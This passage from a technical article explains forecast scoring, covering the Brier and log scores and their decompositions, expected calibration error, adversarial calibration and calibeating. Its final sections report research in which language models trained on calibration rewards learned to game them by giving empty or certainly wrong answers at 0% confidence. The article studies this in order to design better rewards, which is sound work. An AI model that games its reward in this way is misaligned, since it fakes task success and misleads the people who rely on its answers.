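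Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* obtains the same terms by subtracting scores, which also makes them easier to interpret. Relabelling C's groups, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in its group, turns C into B and lowers its score from 0.1375 to 0.127. Reliability is the difference between these two scores, or how much C could improve by relabelling its groups. Resolution is the difference between the relabelled score and the base rate's 0.21, which measures how much the grouping helps once the labels are right. Relabelling D's groups turns D into A, so D has no resolution and its confidence only worsened its score.

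The base rate can be too easy a benchmark, however. Siegert applied the same subtractions to forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score that extends Brier's to numerical quantities. Measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, the forecasts had a resolution of 0.079. But temperatures followed a clear trend, and a simple model based on the previous summer's temperature accounted for nearly half of the apparent skill. Against that model, the forecasts' resolution was only 0.043. The same worry applies to AI systems that repeat market prices, since a copied price can show excellent resolution against the base rate but none against the market.

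The decomposition also doesn't show how much of the remaining loss was avoidable. B's 25 questions at 80% might each have had an 80% chance, or they might have been a mixture of near-certainties and coin tosses that a better-informed forecaster could have separated. B is calibrated either way. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) includes a small constructed data set for which the best possible forecasts are known. An imperfect model has a Brier score of 0.71 on the original scale from 0 to 2. Relabelling would remove 0.19 of this and leave 0.52. The best possible model scores 0.45, so the 0.07 difference comes from lumping together cases that could have been told apart using the data. For real questions, nobody has the best possible model for comparison. Splitting errors into bias, lack of information and noise is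 an attempt to describe the causes behind the record that Murphy's terms summarise.

### The same terms for the log score

In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2009) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule splits into the same three parts. The proof uses entropy and divergence. The entropy of a probability p is the expected loss from reporting p when p is correct. The divergence of a report q from p is the extra expected loss from reporting q instead of p. For the Brier score, these are p(1 − p) and (q − p)².

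In each group, the average loss is the entropy of the observed frequency plus the divergence of the forecast from that frequency. Now suppose the forecaster had reported the base rate in every group. Its average loss would be the entropy of the base rate. By the same rule, it would also be the average entropy of the group frequencies plus the average divergence of the base rate from them. Equating these two expressions and solving for the average entropy of the groups gives the general decomposition:

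- Reliability: the average divergence of the forecasts from the group frequencies
- Resolution: the average divergence of the base rate from the group frequencies
- Uncertainty: the entropy of the base rate

For the log score, entropy is Shannon entropy and divergence is Kullback–Leibler divergence, so all three terms are amounts of information. Uncertainty is how much information the answer to an average question carries for someone who knows only the base rate. Resolution is how much of that information the forecaster's sorting supplies in advance, a quantity that information theorists call mutual information. Reliability is the information lost through bad labels. With natural logarithms, the terms for the 100 questions are:

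| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| B | 0 | 0.191 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| C | 0.073 | 0.191 | 0.611 | 0.493 |
| D | 0.677 | 0 | 0.611 | 1.288 |

B's sorting supplies 31% of the missing information. The log score ranks the four forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but it penalizes C's overconfidence much more. That overconfidence cancels 13% of the benefit of C's resolution under the Brier score and 38% under the log score.

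### When one forecaster is better under every rule

Different scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) use the concept of refinement to describe when one calibrated forecaster is better than another regardless of the rule. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if somebody who had only the first one's forecasts could imitate the second's by adding random noise. The imitation must be calibrated and use each probability as often as the second forecaster does.

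For example, suppose forecaster E starts with B's two groups and rolls a die for each of the 75 questions in the lower group. If the die shows 1 or 2, E moves the question to the upper group. On average, each group then has 50 questions, with about 23.3 "yes" answers in the upper group and 6.7 in the lower. E can label them 46.7% and 13.3% and be calibrated. B's forecasts are enough to produce E's, but no dice will turn E's forecasts back into B's, because E has mixed the likely events with unlikely ones. B is therefore more refined than E and has a better expected score under every strictly proper rule. (Under the Brier score, it is 0.127 against 0.182.)

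The forecaster who always gives the base rate is at the bottom of this ordering, and one who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is at the top. Many pairs in between can't be ranked. Suppose forecaster F gives 0% to 40 events, none of which occur, and 50% to another 60, of which 30 occur. F can recognise some impossible events that B can't, but it can't recognise the very likely ones that B can, so neither could imitate the other. B has the better Brier score, 0.127 against 0.15, and F has the better log loss, 0.416 against 0.420. The two rules disagree because they give different weights to different kinds of information, not because of overconfidence, since both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

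The idea also applies to uncalibrated forecasters if one considers only how they sort questions into groups. Bröcker shows that if randomising one forecaster's forecasts could produce another's, the first forecaster has at least as much resolution. The first forecaster can still score worse, because worse calibration can outweigh higher resolution.

DeGroot and Fienberg also found that averaging two calibrated forecasters can produce an uncalibrated one, which matters for AI systems that combine forecasts. If one forecaster is perfect and another always forecasts the base rate of 30%, their average is 65% for events that happen and 15% for events that don't. Both forecasters are calibrated, but their average isn't, because events given a 65% chance always happen. The average still has perfect resolution, and replacing 65% with 100% and 15% with 0% would restore the perfect forecasts. Choosing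 at random between two calibrated forecasters on each question preserves calibration, but it can't produce a forecaster more refined than both.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

In 2007, Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed that a good forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020), they offered this as a conjecture, and Alexander Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 after specifying which kind of calibration it requires. He used autocalibration, which for yes/no questions is the kind defined above, where a share p of the events given probability p occur.

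Among calibrated forecasters, the sharper one must have the better Brier score if sharpness is measured, as above, by the average of Pₖ(1 − Pₖ). When every forecast Pₖ equals the frequency fₖ, the reliability term is zero and the Brier score equals that average. This is why B's sharpness and Brier score are both 0.127. A calibrated forecaster's resolution also equals the variance of its forecasts, because the forecasts and the group frequencies are the same numbers.

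Sharpness, measured here by the variance of the forecasts, is the resolution a forecaster would have if its probabilities were right. When calibration fails, sharpness and resolution differ. C's forecasts have a variance of 0.152 but a resolution of only 0.083, while D's have a variance of 0.170 and a resolution of zero. Taken at face value, each forecaster's probabilities imply an expected Brier score of 0.0475, but their actual scores would be much worse.

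Tsyplakov pointed out that the principle is hard to use because it requires perfect calibration. Real forecasts are usually at least slightly miscalibrated, and the principle gives no basis for deciding whether to prefer a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who knows more. In the example, it excludes C and admits E, though C has the better Brier score (0.1375 against 0.182). Pohle proposes a more general principle: maximise resolution and minimise miscalibration jointly, with the scoring rule determining how much miscalibration a given gain in resolution can offset. This seems the better guide, and it includes the older principle as a special case.

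Murphy's decomposition also helps diagnose why forecasts are inaccurate. Pohle extends it to single-number forecasts and applies it to average predictions of inflation and growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. These are much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle finds no sign of miscalibration and attributes the decline to a lack of resolution. Recalibrating the forecasts would therefore do little good. The forecasters would need better information or a better way of using it, and some of the shortfall may reflect how hard the economy is to predict.

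### Other names for the same things

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Bröcker notes that resolution is "also called sharpness term". Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, repeats this but later uses "sharpness" to mean a model's tendency to predict with high confidence. D has no sharpness under the first definition and a great deal under the second.

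Silva Filho and colleagues trace some of the history of these terms. In 1963, Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into "validity" and "sharpness". Later authors renamed validity "reliability", and machine-learning researchers now often call it calibration loss. Some authors called Sanders's sharpness "resolution", and others called it "refinement loss". Refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution in Murphy's sense, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel avoid some of the confusion by calling Murphy's first two terms miscalibration and discrimination. The safest way to tell which quantity a paper means is to check whether its formula compares forecasts with outcomes, compares outcomes with the base rate, or uses the forecasts alone.

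### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, take the gap between the average forecast and the share of questions that resolved "yes". Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − q̄_b|

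Here n_b is the number of questions in bin b, q̄_b is their average forecast and ȳ_b is the share that resolved "yes". ECE resembles Murphy's reliability term, but it uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones and groups similar forecasts as well as identical ones. With ten equal bins, ECE is zero for B, 0.10 for C and 0.37 for D.

These values depend on the bins. If a single bin covers the whole range, C's average forecast is 27.5% and D's is 32%, both close to the 30% of questions that resolve "yes". C's ECE falls to 0.025 and D's to 0.02, so D, the guesser, now looks slightly better calibrated than C. Wide bins hide errors because forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low.

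Merging bins can also lower the ECE of real forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table in which the forecaster Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. If every forecast lay at the centre of its bin, the ECE is about 0.049. Merging neighbouring bins to leave five doesn't change it, because the errors in each pair happen to have the same sign. Merging down to two bins reduces it to 0.032, although the forecasts and the weather are the same.

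Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose B changes each forecast by a tiny amount, so that no two are equal, and the bins are so narrow that every question has its own. The observed frequency in each bin is then 0 or 1, and ECE becomes the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the loss that rewards reporting 0% or 100%. B's ECE rises from zero to 0.25, even though its forecasts have barely changed. Murphy's decomposition also fails here because, as Lane points out, when all the forecasts differ, resolution and uncertainty cancel and the reliability term equals the entire Brier score.

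Researchers therefore choose something in between, usually 10, 15 or 20 bins, but all of these choices have problems. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, outcomes will differ from forecasts by chance. If a bin contains ten independent questions at 50%, the share that resolves "yes" will miss 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. With 1,000 questions, the average miss is about 1.3 points. ECE therefore tends to fall as a test set grows, even if the forecaster is no better calibrated, so comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes is biased against the model tested on fewer questions.

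Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of questions instead of equal widths. Lane cites evidence that this reduces the bias, but the bins can become very wide where forecasts are sparse. A small change in one forecast can also push it into another bin and make ECE jump, which is awkward for training methods that rely on small, smooth improvements. ECE also uses absolute gaps, so large relative errors in small probabilities barely change it. Forecasting 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time adds less than one percentage point to ECE, though the forecasts are too low by a factor of ten.

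Binning also creates a problem for the decomposition, because Murphy's three terms generally don't add up to the Brier score if the forecasts in a bin differ. Siegert explains that they add up instead to the score the forecasts would get if each were replaced by its bin's average. Subtracting the relabelled score from the actual one solves this, because the terms then add up by construction. When there are almost as many different forecasts as questions, he recommends relabelling with a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, instead of the frequencies in tiny groups.

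Better binning would not make ECE a proper score. Suppose a forecaster holds B's beliefs, 80% for 25 questions and 13.3% for the other 75, and considers the outcomes independent. If it reports those beliefs honestly, its expected ECE is about 0.039 from chance alone. If it reports 30% for every question, all the forecasts fall into one bin, where more of the chance variation cancels out, and its expected ECE falls to about 0.028. Hiding what it knows about individual questions therefore improves its expected ECE, but would raise its expected Brier loss from 0.127 to 0.21. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, accordingly recommend testing forecasters' expertise with the Brier score and not with a calibration score.

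## Forecasters that are calibrated and know almost nothing

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The simplest example is a base-rate predictor, which assigns the base rate to every question, as forecaster A did with the 100 questions. Because its forecasts are all the same, the questions form a single group whose outcome frequency equals the base rate. Reliability and resolution are therefore both zero, and the Brier score equals the uncertainty term, ō(1 − ō).

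A forecaster can only estimate the base rate in advance, but a rough estimate scores nearly as well as the exact rate. If a forecaster gives every question the probability c and the base rate is ō, its Brier score is (c − ō)² + ō(1 − ō), so missing the base rate by three percentage points adds only 0.0009.

The statistician Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster could be calibrated by always giving the long-run frequency of rain. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. In *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra consider a forecaster who says 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry one. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because it always rains after a forecast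 of 90%. But the Brier score is 0.01, and the forecasts are more useful for planning than a calibrated 50% every day.

### A constant forecast against trained models

Published results allow a comparison between a constant forecast and real AI forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five scoring rules as training rewards. In its data, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions resolved "yes". Suppose a predictor learns only the training rate and forecasts 27% for every test question. The paper includes no such predictor and no skill scores, so the figures for both below are calculated from its published numbers.

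All the constant predictor's forecasts fall into one bin, so its ECE is the gap between the observed frequency of 0.285 and its forecast of 0.27, or 0.015. Its Brier score is 0.015² + 0.285 × 0.715, or 0.204.

The skill score, 1 minus the ratio of a forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, puts such numbers in proportion. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, one that only matches the reference gets zero, and a worse one gets a negative score. If the reference is the test set's own base rate, its Brier score is the uncertainty term, and the skill score equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. That gives:

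| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 27% | 0.015 | 0.204 | −0.1% |
| Untrained model | 0.110 | 0.186 | 8.7% |
| Trained on the log score | 0.043 | 0.165 | 18.9% |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.057 | 0.165 | 19.1% |

The constant forecast has a better ECE than any of the five trained models. Even the lowest ECE in the paper's appendix, 0.031 from a repeat of the log-score training, is twice that of the constant forecast. But the constant forecast has a worse Brier score than all five trained models and the untrained model. Its log score is also worse, at −0.598, compared with −0.559 for the untrained model and −0.513 for the model trained on the log score.

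Some of the trained models' apparent miscalibration is probably due to chance. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that spread its forecasts over ten bins would get an ECE of around 0.03 on 965 questions. Chance affects ECE less when all the forecasts fall in one bin.

Skill scores also account for differences between question sets. A Brier score of 0.165 corresponds to a skill of 19% here, but about −3% on a set where 20% of questions resolve "yes".

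### Base rates by category

A slightly better-informed forecaster could look up a base rate for each category of question. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 questions are about whether something new will happen before a deadline, such as a ceasefire or the repeal of a tariff, and 20% of these resolve "yes". The other 300 are about things like election winners, and 48.3% resolve "yes". The overall base rate is still 28.5%. A lookup table with these two numbers is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution of 0.017. Its Brier score is 0.187 and its skill score is 8%, about the same as the untrained model's.

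These frequencies are invented, but the difference in base rates needed to match the best trained model can be calculated. If two categories make up shares w and 1 − w of the questions and their base rates differ by d, resolution is w(1 − w)d². With the same 70/30 split, the table would match the best trained model if the base rates were about 16% and 59%. Measuring how much a trained model has learned about particular events therefore requires the "yes" rate for each category as well as the overall rate.

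The table has real resolution because event frequencies differ between categories, and those frequencies are a sensible starting point for a forecast. But the table gives the same 20% to a ceasefire that negotiators are about to sign and to one that neither side wants. Using the table as the reference in the skill score measures how much a forecaster improves on it. In this example, the skill of the model trained on the Brier score would fall from 19% to 12%.

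A stricter test of calibration compares forecasts with outcomes within each category. A forecaster that always forecasts 28.5% passes the ordinary test but fails this one, because its forecasts are 8.5 points too high in the first category and about 20 points too low in the second.

A few such checks may not be enough. Foster and Vohra consider weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet ones. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days, and over odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. The failure appears only if someone checks the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

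### Recalibrating a finished forecaster

Some forecasters are good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but assign them the wrong probabilities. Developers can correct this by recalibration, which uses past results to convert the forecaster's outputs into better-calibrated probabilities. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach for neural networks, which adjusts the final outputs to minimise the log loss on separate data. The simplest version, temperature scaling, has one adjustable parameter.

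Temperature scaling divides the log odds of a yes/no forecast q, ln(q/(1 − q)), by a constant. Dividing by 2 turns 95% into 81% and 5% into 19%. Forecaster C, from the earlier example of 100 questions, gave 95% to events that happened 80% of the time and 5% to events that happened 13.3% of the time. Dividing C's log odds by 2 would lower its Brier score from 0.1375 to 0.129, close to the 0.127 it would get with the ideal labels.

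Recalibration adjusts forecasts without using the questions themselves. As long as it keeps different forecasts different, it doesn't change resolution, so the Brier score can improve without the model learning anything new about events. The untrained model in the table has an ECE of 0.110, so shifting the forecasts in each bin to match the observed frequency would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.110², or 0.012. Training on the Brier score lowered it by 0.021. This comparison slightly favors recalibration, because the shifts use hindsight and also correct for chance, but recalibration alone could have produced a large part of the improvement.

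### Forecasters who expect to be calibrated

Recalibrating one's own forecasts raises a puzzle. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run when forecasting each day's weather after seeing what happened on the days before. Given everything the forecaster knows, the expected difference between tomorrow's outcome and the forecast is zero, so by the forecaster's own probabilities these differences must average out to zero over many days. The same is true of any selection of days, such as those that follow rain, provided that each day is chosen before its weather is known.

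The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, which may differ greatly from what happens. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane mentions someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent, but some of their forecasts will soon be wrong.

Dawid found the theorem's implications troubling. Suppose it rained on only 40% of the days when a coherent forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. The forecaster already took this record into account in giving today's 70%, so lowering the forecast to 40% because of the record would contradict the forecaster's own probabilities. Yet lowering it seems obviously sensible. Dawid concluded that people should hold their probabilities tentatively and revise or replace them when they perform badly, even though doing so is incoherent. Kadane objected that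 a complete set of beliefs would already include a response to every possible record, although he accepted that no human could write down such a set.

Kadane's objection seems logically right, but it offers little help to anyone whose beliefs are incomplete. AI forecasters are constructed statistical systems, and Dawid thought the dilemma harmless for such systems because their users never regard them as infallible and will modify them once they conflict with reality.

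### Calibration against an adversary

Dawid left open whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. In his proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast, and the two never agree. For example, a forecast of 30% makes the chance of rain 80%, and a forecast of 70% makes it 30%.

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a simpler construction by Dawid. An adversary who controls the weather makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. This works against any deterministic method, one that always gives the same forecast after the same history, because the adversary can calculate the forecast in advance.

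A forecaster who can choose at random escapes the trap. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a randomised method can bring its forecasts as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. It needs no knowledge of the weather at all. The result is surprising, but a proof from 1995, which *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) writes up, makes it easier to understand:

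1. Treat forecasting as a game with a fixed number of days. The forecaster chooses from a limited list of probabilities, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, and tries to minimise the calibration error. The adversary chooses the weather and tries to maximise it.
2. Suppose the adversary had to announce its strategy first, including any randomisation. The forecaster could then calculate the actual chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest number on the list. Over enough days, the frequencies would come close to the forecasts.
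3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both can randomise, a player who has to commit first can guarantee as good an average result as one who responds to the opponent's announced strategy.
4. The forecaster can therefore commit first too. Some single randomised strategy must keep the expected calibration error small against every possible adversary.

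*Calibrated Forecasts* shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N. An error of 0.1 therefore needs no more than 1,000 days, but an error of 0.01 could take a million.

The adversary in this game may know all past forecasts and outcomes, but not today's random choice. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that the guarantee disappears if the forecast is revealed before the adversary acts. Otherwise, the forecaster needs very little randomness. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes a 1999 method of Foster's that randomises between two neighbouring forecasts. If a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, an adversary who can't see the coin can't make it rain only after the 49% forecasts. If the adversary instead makes it rain on most days, the forecaster can raise its forecasts.

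Foster and Vohra acknowledge that a calibration test cannot distinguish this forecaster from one who knows exactly how the weather works. Stricter tests can fail in the same way. Foster and Vohra describe a method by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra that stays calibrated on every subset of days that a computer program could pick out from past outcomes. It would eventually pass the check for rain after two dry days, and every other check of that kind. Passing them all requires finding patterns in past outcomes, but not understanding what causes rain.

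Sandroni also proved a more general result about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who reported the true probabilities would very probably pass such a test, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can very probably pass it too, by using a suitable randomised strategy.

The Brier score can still help identify expertise. A fixed pass mark, such as 0.2, is not the kind of test Sandroni considered, because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could fail it. If rain depended on a fair coin, for example, that forecaster would score 0.25 and fail. Comparing two forecasters on the same days requires no pass mark. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has a better expected score than one who reports anything else.

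### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues found a way to produce calibrated forecasts without randomising. They imagine a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and tests the forecasts by betting against them at the odds they imply. The forecasts count as bad if the sceptic becomes rich.

Before each forecast, the sceptic must announce a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might give. A positive stake is a bet on "yes", a negative one is a bet on "no", and the sceptic's gain is S(p)(y − p), where y is the outcome. The stake must be a continuous function of the forecast, with no sudden jumps. The forecaster then has a simple defence:

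- If S(p) is zero for some p, forecast that p, and the sceptic wins nothing.
- If S(p) is always positive, forecast 100%. The sceptic is betting on "yes" at odds that cannot make a profit.
- If S(p) is always negative, forecast 0%, for the same reason.

No other cases are possible, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. The sceptic's money therefore never increases, whatever the outcome. The forecasts become calibrated if the sceptic bets on "yes" near forecasts that have been too low and on "no" near forecasts that have been too high. In practice, the forecaster then chooses a number at which its past errors on similar forecasts balance out.

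The method can produce silly forecasts when the test is weak. If the sceptic checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency, the method forecasts 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low in total and 0% whenever they have been too high. The total error never exceeds 1, so the forecasts pass even though every one is completely certain.

Dawid's adversary still controls the weather, but the forecasts settle very close to 50%. It rains when the forecast is just below 50% and stays dry when it is just above. A continuous test can't separate 49.999% from 50.001%, so the forecasts pass. They would also look calibrated to anyone who reads them to a limited number of decimal places.

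Vovk and colleagues stress that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring all the evidence about each case, however useful. They fix this by letting the sceptic's bets depend on the evidence as well as on the forecast. The forecasting method then has to use the evidence too, but only to the extent that the bets do.

### Calibeating

Since anyone can be calibrated by ignoring what they know, Foster and Hart ask whether an expert can become calibrated without losing expertise. Once the outcomes are known, this only requires replacing each of the expert's forecasts with how often the event happened when the expert gave that forecast. Foster and Hart show how to do nearly as well in real time. When the expert says 70%, for example, their method reports how often the event happened on the previous occasions when the expert said 70%.

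For example, if it rains every other day, an expert might forecast a 75% chance of rain before each wet day and 25% before each dry day. The expert's Brier score is 0.0625, all of it due to miscalibration. After the first two days, the corrected forecasts are 100% and 0%, so the average score falls towards zero.

Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", because the new forecasts beat the expert's Brier score by at least the expert's calibration penalty. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states the guarantee formally as a limit over many forecasts. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the frequencies never converge. The simple version may not be calibrated, but a more complicated, randomised version is. Foster and Hart also prove corresponding results for the log score and for several experts at once.

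Calibeating preserves whatever sorting the original forecasts contain, so it is only as good as the expert's sorting. A forecaster who already gives every question the correct base rate has no calibration penalty to remove and no sorting to preserve.

### Calibration as a training target

A language model rewarded only for a low ECE could do very well by answering 27% to every question, and it would have no reason to read the news summaries. Testing calibration separately by category would raise the standard, but a lookup table could still meet it. Calibration alone is therefore a poor training target. Strictly proper scores avoid this failure, as Mimori and colleagues also point out, because they reward a forecaster for giving different probabilities to questions that really differ.

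Calibration still matters to people who act on a forecast. The town in the earlier example can rent flood barriers for £10,000 to prevent £100,000 of damage, so it should rent them whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. Suppose the 100 questions given to forecasters A and C are about 100 possible floods, of which 30 occur. A always says 30%, so the town rents barriers every time and spends £1 million. C says 95% for 25 of the possible floods, so the town spends £250,000 on barriers for those. C says 5% for the other 75, so the town rents nothing and suffers ten floods, which cost £1 million. C knows far more than A and has a much better Brier score, 0.1375 against 0.21, but following C's forecasts costs the town £250,000 more.

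The town's problem is a general one. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that optimising forecasts for a single scoring rule, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for everyone who might use them. Regret is how much worse someone does by following the forecasts than by always taking the single action that would have been best overall. The town's regret is £250,000, because it would have done best by renting barriers every time.

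Calibrated forecasts can't mislead the town like this. If floods follow 5% of the 5% forecasts, not acting on those forecasts is the cheapest policy for that group, and the same reasoning applies to every other forecast and threshold. Taking calibrated forecasts at face value is therefore never worse, over the whole set, than ignoring them. A user could correct C's numbers with its full record, but not from today's 5% alone.

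*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) gives the example of an electricity grid operator, who needs to know the risks of different supply decisions. Its method adjusts the outputs of existing forecasters so that the adjusted forecasts are guaranteed to become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, while eventually matching the score of the best original forecaster. In experiments, a practical version of the method improved both calibration and energy decisions.

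## Scoring an answer together with its probability

Some forecasting questions don't come with a list of possible outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 52,000 such questions. One sample question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model has to supply a name and the probability that it is right.

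Under a strictly proper rule, a model gets its best expected score on a given event only by reporting the probability it believes. Here, though, the model also chooses the event by choosing its answer. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, q the probability the model reports, and c the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Why correctness or calibration alone fails

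The simplest reward is c itself. Its expected value is p, so the most probable answer has the highest expected reward. But the reward doesn't depend on the stated probability q, so a model gets the same reward whether it reports 5% or 100% and has no incentive to report an accurate probability.

In practice, the stated probabilities are too high. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. The trained model answered 63.0% correctly but nearly always gave a confidence of 90–100%. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had given 100% confidence every time. The untrained model was already overconfident, with an accuracy of 39.7% and an ECE of 0.53, so on HotpotQA its ECE fell as accuracy rose. On six other data sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40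 to 0.46.

Rewarding only calibrated confidence fails in a worse way. Under the negative Brier score, −(q − c)², an honest report has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), where p is the answer's chance of being right. This is −0.24 when p is 60%, but zero, the maximum, when the answer is certainly wrong. A model could name Napoleon as Ukraine's next prime minister, report 0% and get a perfect score.

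Models do learn this trick. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* continued training the 63% model on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made its Brier score and ECE perfect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) got near-zero accuracy on four data sets with either the Brier score or the log score as the only reward.

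This isn't possible with yes/no questions, because the question fixes the event. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) could therefore train a 14-billion-parameter forecaster on the negative Brier score alone. For open-ended answers, one workaround is to train for accuracy first, then apply the calibration reward only to the text after the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tried this and kept accuracy at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

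### The combined reward

The same paper's main proposal is to add the two rewards together, a method it calls Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The reward is c − (q − c)², which gives:

- Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q²
- Wrong answer: −q²

Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives the expected reward:

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the usual Brier penalty for misreporting, so the best report for any answer is q = p. An honest report then scores p² on average, which increases with p, so the best answer is the most probable one. If three candidates for prime minister have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, naming one of them and reporting the true probability scores an average of 0.25, 0.09 or 0.04 respectively. An impossible answer reported at 0% scores 0. Naming the favourite but reporting 90% lowers the average score from 0.25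 to 0.09.

Tan and colleagues connect rewards of this kind to a quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the quiz's threshold. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. A model that reports 70% is in effect answering every quiz with a threshold below 70%. If each quiz is weighted by 2(1 − t), adding up the scores for all thresholds from 0 to q gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

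### How large the bonus for a right answer must be

The combination works only if the bonus for being right is large enough. Suppose the model receives a bonus λ for a right answer and incurs a penalty S(q, c) under some proper rule, where q is the probability it reports and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right rises slightly above p, the model slightly more often receives λ and incurs S(p, 1) instead of S(p, 0). Adjusting the report to the new chance makes no first-order difference, because the report was already optimal. The expected reward therefore rises with p as long as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ.

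For the Brier score this difference is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. But a bounded penalty isn't sufficient by itself. If the Brier penalty counts double and the bonus stays at 1, an honest report scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative for every answer with less than a 50% chance, so the model does better by giving up on those questions.

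With the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is enough for every p. If the bonus is 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reported, has an expected score of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer reported at 0% scores 0. A model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right therefore does better by giving a certainly wrong answer and reporting 0%.

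Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on a 3-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems, and the modified HotpotQA leaves out some of the paragraphs, so that some questions lack the information needed to answer them. These are the accuracies after training:

| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
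|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 95.3% | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 95.3% | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 93.9% | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The two reward functions that favor giving up lowered accuracy, and on the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell most, proportionally, on the hard questions. But the incentive poorly predicts how much a model will give up. Doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy on the hard BigMath problems, although the model solves only a third of them, yet it wiped out accuracy on DeepMath.

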